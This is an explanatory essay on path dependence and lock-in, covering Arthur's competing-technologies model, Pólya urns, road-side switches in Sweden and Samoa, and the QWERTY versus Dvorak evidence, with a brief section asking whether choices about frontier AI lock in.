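# Critical junctures and path dependence: when a choice locks in, and whether choices about frontier AI do

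## What it means for a choice to lock in

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Economists have applied the idea to keyboards, railways and cities, and political scientists have applied it to party systems, laws and health policy. A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a given outcome than they are before or after it. Both ideas concern early choices that continue to shape events after the reasons for them are gone.

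The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrates the point with an imaginary island where cars arrive at about the same time. Drivers may keep to the left or the right, and none has a preference. At first the traffic is a muddle. But each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it, because a driver who keeps to the same side as the others avoids meeting them head-on. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too, and eventually every car keeps to the same side, though nobody could have predicted which.

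Traffic settles on one side of the road because of increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive the more people have already chosen it. Here the returns come from a network effect, since drivers gain from being compatible with other drivers. Among the other sources of increasing returns, Arthur points to technologies that improve because people use them, as supersonic aircraft did once designers had some experience of them in flight.

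Arthur suggests that which side wins may depend on a few drivers' reactions, the timing of some traffic lights, or a dog running into the road. These count as "small events" because an observer of the island doesn't know about them, however well that observer understands the drivers' preferences and options. The island therefore meets the condition of contingency, which is that more than one outcome was attainable from the same starting point. Contingency does not require pure chance, since an observer who knew about the dog and everything else could perhaps have predicted the result.

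Once all the cars keep left, the island has reached lock-in, a state that ordinary changes in costs or preferences no longer dislodge. If the government offered a small payment to any driver who moved to the right, no sensible driver would take it, because the first to move would drive into oncoming traffic. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and gives the rules of the road as an example. Each driver conforms because everyone else will. Old equipment often stays in use merely because its owners have already paid for it, and the economic historian Douglas Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. The island's convention outlasts its cars, because each replacement has to fit in with the traffic already there.

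The dog can explain why the island came to keep left rather than right, but not why it still does fifty years later. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, insists on this distinction and warns against reading Arthur's phrase "lock-in by small historical events" too literally. The small event selects one of several stable states, and the incentives drivers face once they are in that state keep them there.

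A locked-in choice can still be reversed, but only at a switching cost, the cost to a user or an institution of moving from one option to another. For a lone driver on the island, that cost is a collision. For the island as a whole, it is new signs, rebuilt junctions, buses with doors on the other side, and the trouble of getting everyone to switch on the same morning. Sweden moved from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, although 83 percent of those voting in a 1955 plebiscite had wanted to stay on the left, according to David Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. Parliament approved the change in 1963 by almost six to one. Officials had estimated the cost at about 16 million kronor in 1943, but by 1967 the estimate was over 600 million. Inflation can account for only a small part of that rise. The switch had become much more expensive because the country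 had far more traffic to convert.

### When early events wash out

In other processes, the effect of an early chance event fades. Suppose the island also has two equally good roads to its harbour, and each gets slower as more cars use it. If chance sends most drivers down the coast road on the first morning, the inland road soon becomes quicker, and drivers shift until the two take about equal time. They would have reached the same split if the first morning had gone differently. This is a case of diminishing returns, where an option becomes less attractive as more people choose it. The standard textbook model of a market assumes diminishing returns. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which grows costlier as the good dam sites run out, so other ways of generating electricity keep a share of the market.

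A process is ergodic if different sequences of small early events almost always lead to the same long-run outcome. The harbour traffic is ergodic, so an analyst can explain why the roads carry equal traffic by looking at the roads and ignoring the first morning. The choice of side is not ergodic. Arthur argues that it would be a mistake to assume the winning side was better, and that the real cause may be hard to identify even afterwards.

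*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) shows that increasing returns and path dependence can each occur without the other. If all the island's drivers had learned to drive in a country that keeps left, they would keep left here whatever order they arrived in. Each additional car would still increase the benefit of keeping left, but the outcome would never have been in doubt. A constraint can also make early choices matter without increasing returns. If the island has money for one bridge and two places to put it, its layout will differ for generations depending on which proposal reaches the treasury first, even if bridges don't become more attractive as more are built.

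Page would reserve "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events affects what happens next, which is stricter than most writers' usage. If each newcomer to Arthur's island looks only at how many cars already keep to each side, the order in which earlier drivers chose sides makes no difference once those numbers are known. The looser usage is now so common that the island counts as a standard case of path dependence. Still, it is useful to ask of any historical account whether the same events in a different order would have led to a different outcome.

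### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who say that a choice locked in often mean four things at once: that another outcome was possible, that the actual outcome has persisted, that it is worse than an alternative, and that one decision caused it. A few changes to the island example show that any of these can be true while the other three are false.

On an island with only a dozen cars, the custom of driving on the left or the right drifts back and forth as people come and go. The outcome is contingent, because another is possible at every point, but it doesn't last, neither side is worse than the other, and nobody decides for anybody else. To show that an outcome was contingent, a historian needs evidence that the alternative could have happened, for example that similar places ended up with it.

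The island would also still keep left a century later if its drivers had all learned in a country that keeps left, but then no change in the order of early events would have altered the result. Neither side is better, and no ruling would have been needed. The outcome would persist because new drivers kept arriving from the same country with the same habits. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, list "constant causes" of this sort as a distinctive rival to any explanation that appeals to a past turning point. Long survival on its own is therefore weak evidence of path dependence.

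An outcome can also be worse than an alternative without being either contingent or lasting. Suppose the same drivers bring cars with the steering wheel on the left, which suit traffic that keeps right. In *Jackson vs. Attorney General*, the Samoan judge Nelson (2009) explained that someone driving such a car on the left cannot see past the vehicle in front and may have to edge over the centre line to overtake. The newcomers all keep left anyway, out of habit, so the island starts with the worse arrangement. After a bad first month, while cars are still few, they drift over to the right without anyone ordering it.

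Finally, suppose a festival brings in hundreds of cars from a neighbouring island that keeps left, and the chief of police orders everyone to keep left for the week. The chief's decision caused the switch, but any competent chief would have given the same order, it was the best rule for that week, and the island went back to the right on Monday. A decision can therefore cause an outcome even when there was no real alternative and the effect doesn't last.

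Real cases mix the four, sometimes in unexpected ways. Samoa had driven on the right for more than a hundred years when the government moved the country to the left to match Australia and New Zealand, as RNZ's *Samoa's drivers keep left under new road rules* (2009) reported. The old rule clearly persisted, and there was clearly a single decision, but that decision ended the arrangement; how Samoa came to keep right is a separate matter. Whether the old side was worse depends on whose costs one counts and over what period. By Nelson's figures, more than three-quarters of the country's 18,789 vehicles had the steering wheel on the left, so keeping right suited the cars Samoans already owned. Keeping left suited the cars that relatives in Australia and New Zealand could send them, and a year later, RNZ reported, the prime minister counted affordable cars among the aims achieved.

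Economists have argued longest over whether path-dependent outcomes are inferior. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea, hold that path dependence should trouble economists only where it produces a remediable error, an inferior outcome that a feasible arrangement could have avoided or could still correct at a net gain. They doubt that such errors last, because anyone who sees one has a chance to profit by fixing it. David replies that path dependence describes how a process runs and implies nothing about the quality of the result. A system may lock in to the best available state, to one as good as any other, or to one that everybody regrets. His later paper *Path dependence* (2007) calls the regrettable cases "QWERTY-effects", after the typewriter keyboard that became the field's most disputed example. Puffert observes that the two camps often failed to address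 each other's arguments, because market failure was the critics' main concern and had never been the proponents'.

David has the stronger case on the definition. The island's traffic is path-dependent even though left and right are equally good. But the critics' question still matters, because anyone deciding whether to intervene needs to know if there is anything to gain. Neither definition settles a middle case. David notes that people can be content to go on as they are because no one can arrange for everyone to change together, even though all would be happier if they did. Whether that counts as an error depends on how much money and effort it would take to arrange the change.

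### Where the two ideas come from

The economic literature took shape in the 1980s. Paul David, an economic historian, built on older work about equipment whose parts have to fit together, while Arthur, according to Puffert, reasoned by analogy from positive feedback in the natural sciences. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Introduction*, date the older political literature from 1967, when Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced European party systems to a few historic conflicts whose results then "froze". In 1991, Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier produced a synthesis, studying how eight Latin American states first brought organised labour into politics. Their *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* defines critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically take different forms in different countries and, by hypothesis, leave different legacies. The two traditions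 have since borrowed from each other, but economists still tend to look for small events with large effects, whereas most political scientists in this tradition look for upheavals.

### Why the question matters for AI

Many scenarios for advanced AI depend on one decisive moment. In some, the first company to automate its own research pulls so far ahead that nobody catches up. In others, the rules governments write over a few years set the terms for decades, or someone gives an AI system authority that no one can later take back. People who propose these scenarios usually make four claims together: the outcome could go either way, it will last, it may be bad, and a single choice will settle it.

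Acting early matters as much as the scenarios suggest only if the outcome is open, lasting and in the hands of a few people at one time. If the result will not last, people can correct a mistake later. If it will last but comes from thousands of separate purchases and design choices, guarding one moment protects very little. If the outcome was never open, preparing for it makes more sense than trying to steer it. For technology policy in general, David similarly argues that governments should ask whether now is the time to act in a particular market.

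We have to judge whether choices about frontier AI lock in without the benefit of hindsight. Collier and Munck's rule for historians is "no legacy, no critical juncture", and frontier AI is too recent to have left the kind of legacy they mean. We can instead examine whether returns really increase with adoption, how hard it would be to switch away, and whether anyone could make everyone switch at once, as the Swedish parliament did when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right.

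## How increasing returns turn small early events into a lasting outcome

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall considered an industry in which every firm's costs fall as it grows. He reasoned that whichever firm got a good start would end up with the whole market, but he could not work out which firm that would be. According to Arthur's *Increasing Returns*, economists knew for decades that the outcome could not be determined, and they had no way to handle the problem. Arthur modeled the market one purchase at a time, with the next buyer chosen at random. Four leading journals rejected his 1983 paper on this approach over the next six years. The *Economic Journal* published a version of it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

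### The model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each buyer, or "agent", keeps the old equipment until it fails, then has to choose A or B immediately and stay with it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody sets its price or promotes it. Agents know what A and B would be worth to them today, and they choose the one worth more to them.

There are equal numbers of two types of agent. R-agents have a natural preference for A, and S-agents for B. What an agent gets from a technology also depends on how many people have already adopted it, a number written n_A for A and n_B for B:

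| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The first term in each cell reflects the agent's own taste, so a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s are the value each earlier adoption adds. They are positive under increasing returns, negative under diminishing returns and zero under constant returns. As a running example, suppose each earlier adoption adds 0.1 for everyone, R-agents prefer A by 2, and S-agents prefer B by 3.

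Small events enter the model through the timing of equipment failures, which determines the order in which agents choose. If one agent's boiler bursts in March and another's lasts until May, the first agent chooses before the second. An observer knows every number in the table but not when each agent's old equipment will fail, so to the observer, the next agent is equally likely to be an R or an S.

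The outcome now depends on A's lead, d = n_A − n_B. At first each agent follows their own taste, so an R-agent raises the lead by one and an S-agent lowers it by one. The lead therefore follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses.

The walk changes when one technology gets far enough ahead that the other's natural supporters start choosing it too. An S-agent prefers A when a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B, which is the same as d exceeding U, where U = (b_S − a_S)/s. Similarly, an R-agent prefers B once d falls below −L, where L = (a_R − b_R)/r. In the example, U is 3 divided by 0.1, or 30, and L is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20.

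Beyond either point, both types buy the leading technology. Each purchase extends the lead and gives the next agent more reason to do the same. U and −L are therefore absorbing barriers, which means a walk that reaches one never comes back. A random walk between two such barriers is certain to reach one eventually, so one technology ends up with all the new buyers.

Lock-in can happen while the market still looks evenly divided. If A's lead reaches 30 at the 600th adoption, 315 agents have chosen A and 285 have chosen B, so A's share is only 52.5 percent. But every later agent chooses A, and by the 6,000th adoption A's share is about 95 percent.

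The order in which agents arrive can decide the outcome. With 30 R-agents and 30 S-agents, if all the R-agents come first, A is 30 ahead when the first S-agent arrives, and all 60 agents choose A. The reverse order leads all 60 to choose B. If the two types alternate, the market splits 30–30 and neither option has locked in.

### The odds, and how long the contest lasts

The chance that A wins follows from the fact that the coin is fair. Averaged over all the ways the queue could form, the lead stays at zero. When the contest ends, the lead is either U, with some probability P, or −L, with probability 1 − P. So P·U − (1 − P)·L must equal zero, which gives

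P = L/(L + U).

In the example, P is 20/50, or 0.4. A is less likely to win because S-agents prefer B more strongly than R-agents prefer A. A needs a lead of 30 to win over the S-agents, while B needs only 20 to win over the R-agents.

A similar argument gives the average length of the contest. Each adoption changes the lead from d to d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of the squares of those two numbers is d² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per adoption on average. At the end, the squared lead is U² with probability P and L² otherwise, which averages L × U. The contest therefore takes L × U adoptions on average, which is 20 × 30 = 600 in the example. Individual contests vary widely, and B could lock in after 20 adoptions if the first 20 agents were all S-agents, though the odds against that are about a million to one.

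These figures assume that an agent who finds the two payoffs equal chooses the leader. If such agents follow their own taste instead, each barrier moves out by one step, A's chance becomes 0.404, and the average wait becomes 651 adoptions.

The assumption that the two types are equally common matters far more. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note on the 1989 paper, gives the formula for unequal numbers. In the example, A's chance rises from 40 to 64 percent if 51 percent of arrivals are R-agents, and to 98 percent if 55 percent are. One technology still takes the market, but anyone who knew the mix of buyers could have predicted which one. Small events decide the outcome only when tastes are nearly balanced or the barriers are close enough for a short run of luck to reach.

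The example also shows why Arthur thinks the timing of policy matters so much. If a government pays every buyer of B a subsidy of 1 from the start, S-agents favour B by 4 and R-agents favour A by only 1. The barriers move to 40 and −10, and A's chance drops from 40 to 20 percent. If the government waits until A is 100 ahead, even an S-agent gets 7 more from A than from B, and the gap widens with every sale. A subsidy of 1 then changes nobody's choice. A subsidy above 12 makes R-agents choose B too, so B gets every sale. Arthur describes a government that tries to keep both technologies alive this way as working on a razor's edge, because small subsidies do nothing and large ones drive out the former leader.

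### Diminishing and constant returns

If each adoption subtracts 0.1 from the payoff instead of adding it, R-agents switch to B when A gets more than 20 ahead, and S-agents switch to A when B gets more than 30 ahead. The same barriers are now reflecting, so a walk that reaches one turns back. The lead can't grow much beyond these limits while total adoptions keep rising, so A's share approaches one half. After 10,000 adoptions, it must be within about 0.2 percentage points of one half, whatever order the agents arrived in.

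Under constant returns there are no barriers, because R-agents always buy A and S-agents always buy B. The lead has no limit, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions the lead is typically about 100, which puts A's share only half a percentage point from 50%, so the market again tends to an even split.

Arthur compares the three cases on four properties. A process is predictable if the observer can forecast market shares ever more accurately as the market grows. It is ergodic if the effects of early events fade. It is flexible if a small change in payoffs, made at any stage, can still affect later choices. *Dynamic Modeling of Competing Technology Designs, Pricing and Consumer Dynamics* (Fellman, Groothuis and colleagues, 2007) restates the efficiency test from Arthur's later work, in which a process is efficient if the less-adopted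 technology would not have had a higher payoff had people developed it equally far.

| Returns | Always efficient? | Always flexible? | Predictable? | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Constant returns fail on flexibility for a dull reason, which is that a small subsidy is too weak to overcome anyone's taste.

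A market can settle on the inferior technology even when an observer could predict the outcome exactly. Puffert reproduces a second example from the 1989 paper, in which all agents are alike and chance plays no part. Technology A returns 10 to its first adopter, and its return rises by 0.1 with each adoption. B returns only 4 at first, but its return rises by 0.3. The first agent chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later agent chooses it too. After 90 adoptions A returns 19, whereas B would have returned 31 if everyone had chosen it. The market stays with A because no agent has a reason to accept B's lower early returns for the benefit of later adopters.

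### When one technology takes everything and when the market splits

In Arthur's model, an agent's choice flips suddenly at a barrier, but often popularity just makes an option somewhat more likely to attract the next person. The usual model for this is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, add another of the same colour, and repeat indefinitely.

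Red's chance of coming up next equals its current share of the urn, so each red draw makes another more likely. Even so, neither colour takes over. If red has 60 percent of the balls, it gets 60 percent of the new balls on average, so its expected share stays at 60 percent. Early draws move the share a lot because there are few balls in the urn, and later draws hardly move it. The share therefore settles at a level that depends on the early draws. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any share between 0 and 100 percent. After two draws, for example, two reds, two blacks and one of each all have a probability of one third.

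Monopoly requires stronger feedback. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its share raised to some power. With a power of 2, a technology that holds 60 percent of the market gets the next buyer 69 percent of the time, so its share tends to grow. With a power of one half, it gets the next buyer only 55 percent of the time, so its share tends to shrink. The survey reports that any power above 1 drives one share to 100 percent, with the winner depending on early chance events, and that any power below 1 makes the shares equal in the long run. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) extends the analysis to technologies with different feedback functions. Some of those markets settle on unequal shares that do not depend on how the process began, so unequal shares alone do not show that early events affected the outcome.

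Early luck can also leave a lasting imbalance without a monopoly. Suppose each new customer asks three earlier adopters what they chose, then follows the majority with probability p and otherwise goes against it. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) puts the threshold for a rule of this kind at p = 5/6. Below that value the market returns to an even split, but above it the even split is unstable, and if p is 0.9 the market ends up at roughly 85 to 15 in favour of one technology or the other. The smaller technology survives indefinitely because some customers always go against the majority, but it can no longer reach an equal share.

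### Increasing returns without path dependence, and the reverse

Page uses urns like these to separate increasing returns from path dependence. One starts with a red, a maroon, a green and a brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely to come up next, so no colour has increasing returns. But each pair behaves like one colour in the ordinary Pólya urn, and the split between the pairs depends on early luck. Something similar could happen if a motorway made a suburb worth building and the suburb made another motorway worth building, even if neither directly encouraged more of its own kind.

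In another of his urns, both colours have increasing returns, but brown is certain to win. The urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which slightly raises maroon's share. Drawing brown adds a number of brown balls that doubles every round. Brown is bound to come up eventually, and its share then approaches 100 percent.

Page thinks the contest between petrol, steam and electric cars was like this second urn. All three improved with use, and electric cars outsold petrol cars at first. But electricity couldn't be carried in a can, and the existing supply was in the cities, while most Americans lived in the country. He argues that if history were rerun a million times, petrol would win almost every time. Arthur attributes the outcome to early luck. According to the 1983 paper, petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one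 or two petrol designs happened to be better than the steam designs, and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then moved to petrol. Page's argument works well against electric cars but is weaker against steam cars, which also burned liquid fuel and are the rival Arthur has in mind. But Arthur's case for steam rests on engineering studies of what it might have become with equal development, and those are hard to test.

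Page also distinguishes two meanings of "history matters". A process is outcome-dependent if what happens now depends on what happened before. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run pattern also depends on what happened before. An urn that gains a ball of the opposite colour after each draw is only outcome-dependent, because each draw affects the next but the urn always tends towards an even mix. Page's historical example is the settlement of the American West. Where people moved in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the previous three years, but settlers would probably have reached California even without the gold strike. It is therefore much easier to show that one event influenced the next than to show that it changed the long-run outcome.

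### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur traces increasing returns to four main sources. The first is high fixed costs. A railway has to pay for its track however little freight it carries, so its cost per ton falls as traffic grows, and lower rates then attract more traffic. The second is learning through use, as with supersonic aircraft, and the third is coordination, as with the island's drivers. The fourth is expectations. People who think a standard will prevail have a reason to adopt it now, and adopting it helps it prevail.

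These sources of increasing returns behave differently as a market grows. Fixed costs matter less per user once there are many users, and the easy improvements to a design eventually run out. Coordination gains can continue for as long as new users need to deal with existing ones. Expectations can influence adoption before anyone has bought anything. The simple model treats all of them as a constant bonus per adoption, and several of its results depend on that simplification.

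### Where the result fails

If the bonus runs out early, there may be no lock-in. Suppose that in the running example each technology stops improving after its fifteenth adoption. Popularity can then add at most 1.5, which is less than either type's attachment to its favourite, so no lead will change anyone's mind and the two technologies share the market. Arthur accepts this exception. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, simulated a version of the model in which tastes vary smoothly across buyers, and switched the increasing returns off at different points. They concluded that lock-in requires returns that continue to stabilise the result, so even a technology that won years ago is secure only if people still gain something by choosing it.

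A bonus that keeps growing may also grow too slowly to guarantee lock-in. Suppose each doubling of a technology's users adds 1 to its payoff. To win over the S-agents, who prefer B by 3, A needs eight times as many users as B. That could easily happen among the first dozen buyers. After 10,000 adoptions, it would take a split of about 8,889 to 1,111. Chance will practically never produce that from an even start, because the barriers widen faster than the random walk spreads. Such a market will most likely never lock in unless it does so early. Arthur notes that, in general, lock-in is certain only if the barriers widen no faster than roughly the square root of the number of adoptions.

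Even with fixed barriers, lock-in may take longer than the market lasts. Halving the bonus per adoption doubles the distance to both barriers and so quadruples the average wait, from 600 adoptions to 2,400 in the running example. *Competing Technologies* (2010), a simulation study of Arthur's model, found that lock-in always occurred at one strength of network effect, but often did not occur among 10,000 adopters when the effect was half as strong. A mathematical guarantee of lock-in given infinitely many buyers is therefore little help in predicting whether lock-in will occur for a product that will be obsolete in five years.

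Ownership changes the model more deeply, because an owner can charge later buyers for the benefits that early buyers create. Liebowitz and Margolis made this point about the example in which B starts at 4 and improves quickly. If a firm owns B, it has to offer the first buyer a discount of just over 6 to match A, but each sale improves B by 0.3, so the discount shrinks to nothing after 20 sales. The discounts total a little over 63. By the ninetieth sale B is worth 31, against 10 for an A that nobody has developed, so the firm can recover the discounts from a handful of customers and the inferior outcome never happens.

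The argument is sound if the firm knows that B will improve faster. Puffert replies that in the cases proponents cite, people usually did not know this in time, and the early payoffs were misleading. Some technologies also have no owner who could collect the later profits. Arthur considered giving early adopters a limited right to compensation from later ones, but thought a narrow right would be easy to get around and a broad one would stop other people from exploring the technology. Strategic pricing therefore makes a foreseeable mistake less likely without making the outcome predictable. When two firms price aggressively and neither knows how its product will develop, events along the way can still decide which wins.

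Buyers can avoid getting locked in to A if they can see that B will be better for everyone and can agree to move together. But a buyer choosing between standards also has to guess what other buyers will do. Once enough people expect A to win, S-agents may choose it when its lead is well below 30, or before it has any lead. The 1989 paper concludes that rational expectations can make lock-in more likely. In the 1983 version, Arthur adds that such expectations can be self-fulfilling even when they have little basis.

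Finally, Arthur's agents choose one technology and never give it up, but many real users keep two products for a while and drop the one they use less. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) includes this behavior. In the model, people adopt a technology after enough recent exposure to it, may use both, and abandon one when nothing reinforces the habit. The paper leaves out prices and technical improvement to see how much of the history of product replacement these habits alone could reproduce. One pattern it compares with the model is the "illusion of resilience", in which an established technology holds its position for years because its challenger faces high initial barriers, then loses it quickly once the challenger gets past them. Until then, the established technology's sales figures may look the same as those of a technology that has locked in.

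## The QWERTY keyboard: the argument and the evidence

The standard English keyboard, QWERTY, is named after the first six letters of its top letter row. Its designers arranged the keys in the 1870s for a machine whose moving parts tended to jam, and the layout remained standard after the jamming was fixed and computers replaced typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used it to show how a market could lock in to what he called "the wrong system". Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system. This dispute is easier to test with keyboards than with most technologies because, as Lewin (2001) points out in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, typists care mainly about speed and accuracy, and researchers can measure both without relying on what people buy.

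### How typists came to hold the layout in place

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on his writing machine in 1867. Metal typebars hung in a ring below the paper, each with a letter on its end, and pressing a key swung its bar up to print. If a typist struck two keys in quick succession, the bars could clash and stick. The paper hid the printing point, so the typist might print the same letter many times before lifting the carriage and seeing the mistake. Sholes started from an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged it by trial and error to reduce the clashes. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture, and its mechanics brought the layout close to its present form.

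QWERTY's early position in the market was insecure. The typewriter that used it cost $125 and went on sale during a depression, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival inventors were finding ways to avoid typebar clashes, for instance by putting the type on a revolving sleeve. The Hammond and Blickensderfer machines came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held DHIATENSOR, ten letters that are enough to spell more than 70 percent of English words.

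At first, typists could also change layouts with little effort. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) draws on about 600 letters and other documents left by Sholes's business partner, James Densmore. In November 1872 Densmore was trying out a new arrangement of the keys and complained that "I had to unlearn as well as learn". But this was only the second letter he had tried to write with the new arrangement, and by the end of the letter he was becoming quite familiar with it.

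Touch typing made switching to another keyboard layout much harder, because touch typists memorize the positions of the keys on one layout. According to David, the method arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. He argues that touch typing gave the typewriter business three features that together produced lock-in: technical interrelatedness, system scale economies and quasi-irreversible investment.

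Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to match. An office got more out of a QWERTY machine if it could hire typists who knew QWERTY, and a typist's training was useful only in offices with the right machines. Businesses invested in the typewriters, and typists invested in their own training. Because typists could take their skills to another employer, a business had little reason to pay for training on a better layout. Remington sold training courses itself, and Smithsonian Magazine notes that companies wanting to hire its graduates had to stock its machines.

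System scale economies arose because each office or student that chose QWERTY made it cheaper for the other group to use. An office that bought a QWERTY machine gave students a reason to learn QWERTY, and students who learned it gave other offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines. David compares the students' choices to draws from a Pólya urn. He adds that QWERTY's lead was slender but may have been enough once people expected it to grow.

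Typing skill is a quasi-irreversible investment because a touch typist who changes layouts has to relearn much of the skill. This explains why manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists and not the reverse. During the 1880s, changing a machine's layout became cheaper, since a maker that had done away with typebars could put the letters in any order. Retraining the typists became more expensive, because there were more of them and they had more to unlearn. A maker of Ideal machines could therefore offer QWERTY at little cost and sell to every office that employed QWERTY typists.

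David dates lock-in to the mid-1890s because companies whose machines didn't need the QWERTY layout had begun to adopt it by then. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY, under the name "the Universal", as an option in place of the Ideal layout. Sholes had rearranged the keys because typebars clashed, but the layout was now spreading, even to machines without typebars, because typists knew it.

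### The experiments with Dvorak's keyboard

All this could be true of a good keyboard, so David needed a better one before he could call QWERTY the wrong system. He chose the one that August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, designed with W. L. Dealey in the early 1930s. Dvorak put the vowels under the left hand and the most common consonants under the right. Time magazine reported his finding that 70 percent of strokes fell on the home row, where the fingers rest, compared with 32 percent on QWERTY. David mentioned the speed records that Dvorak typists held, and US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

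Liebowitz and Margolis could not find the Navy report at several major libraries. They found a copy held by a group called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. They later described it for general readers in *Typing Errors*, an article in *Reason* magazine.

The Navy's trainers retrained 14 typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, the typists' average speed had risen 75 percent, from 32 words a minute to 56. In the second part of the study, 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent, from 29 words a minute to about 37.

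The comparison was weak from the start. The Dvorak group had above-average dexterity but typed well below the Navy's standard, so almost any practice might have helped them. The report has no aptitude scores for the QWERTY group and no information about how the Navy chose these typists, who trained them, or whether their machines were in equally good order.

The Navy's researchers also measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but compared the QWERTY typists' average on the first four tests with their average on the last four, because three of them had scored zero at the beginning. Averaging raised the starting score, because the typists were already improving over those four tests, and lowered the final score. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the higher starting score alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The Dvorak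 group still comes out ahead after correcting for this, so the case against the study also depends on how the Navy picked and trained the two groups.

Dvorak had an interest in the result. He owned the patent and had received at least $130,000 in research grants from the Carnegie Commission for Education. He was also serving in the Navy as its leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Earle Strong, who later ran a rival study, says Dvorak conducted the experiment, as does a 1961 history that Galbraith and Kay cite. Parkinson (1972), in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, credits it to a group of Navy management engineers and doesn't mention that Dvorak took part. Parkinson was an enthusiast who had converted his own typewriter to Dvorak's layout.

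Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran his study in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which was considering a change of keyboard for federal offices. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued practising on Dvorak while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and Strong also found the Dvorak typists less accurate. He concluded that retraining would never repay its cost and recommended extra QWERTY practice.

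Two smaller studies from the 1970s had results closer to Strong's than to the Navy's. The table gives the results as Reason printed them.

| Study | Time on Dvorak | Speed compared with the same typists' old QWERTY speed | Parallel training on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75 percent faster | Yes, but measured differently |
| Strong, 1956 | Over 100 hours | About equal | Yes, once speeds were equal |
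| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6 percent faster | No |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | At most 97.6 percent of the old speed | No |

The Navy typists' low starting speed may explain part of the difference, since someone who types 32 words a minute can improve a lot without having much speed to lose.

Supporters of Dvorak's keyboard in turn accuse Strong of holding a grudge against Dvorak and of publicly opposing any new layout before he began his experiment, according to ITOTD's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a popular account. If they are right, his account of who ran the Navy study is also unreliable. His experiment had only 20 typists, too few to detect a small difference, and Lewin reports that even Liebowitz and Margolis think it has flaws. But the Western Electric and Oregon State results don't depend on Strong's honesty, and they also show that typists needed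 about 100 hours to recover their old speed.

A larger problem with all four experiments is that they measure whether a trained QWERTY typist should switch, and David's theory already predicts that switching will be expensive. If Strong's typists needed 100 hours to regain their old speed, that is good evidence that typing skill is quasi-irreversible, but weaker evidence about which layout would be better for someone who had never typed. Strong's second phase bears on that question more directly, because it suggests that QWERTY typists would end up faster, but they had years of experience on their layout and the other group had a few weeks.

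Experiments with beginners would be more informative, but the available ones are poor. Dvorak and his colleagues compared seventh- and eighth-graders learning Dvorak at a University of Chicago laboratory school with students learning QWERTY at ordinary high schools. The QWERTY students were older, took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. Even in this comparison, the Dvorak students' advantage seemed to shrink as training continued. Parkinson describes a programme in Tacoma, Washington, in which 2,700 students took Dvorak courses and the older ones learned in a third of the usual time, but he gives no details of a comparison group.

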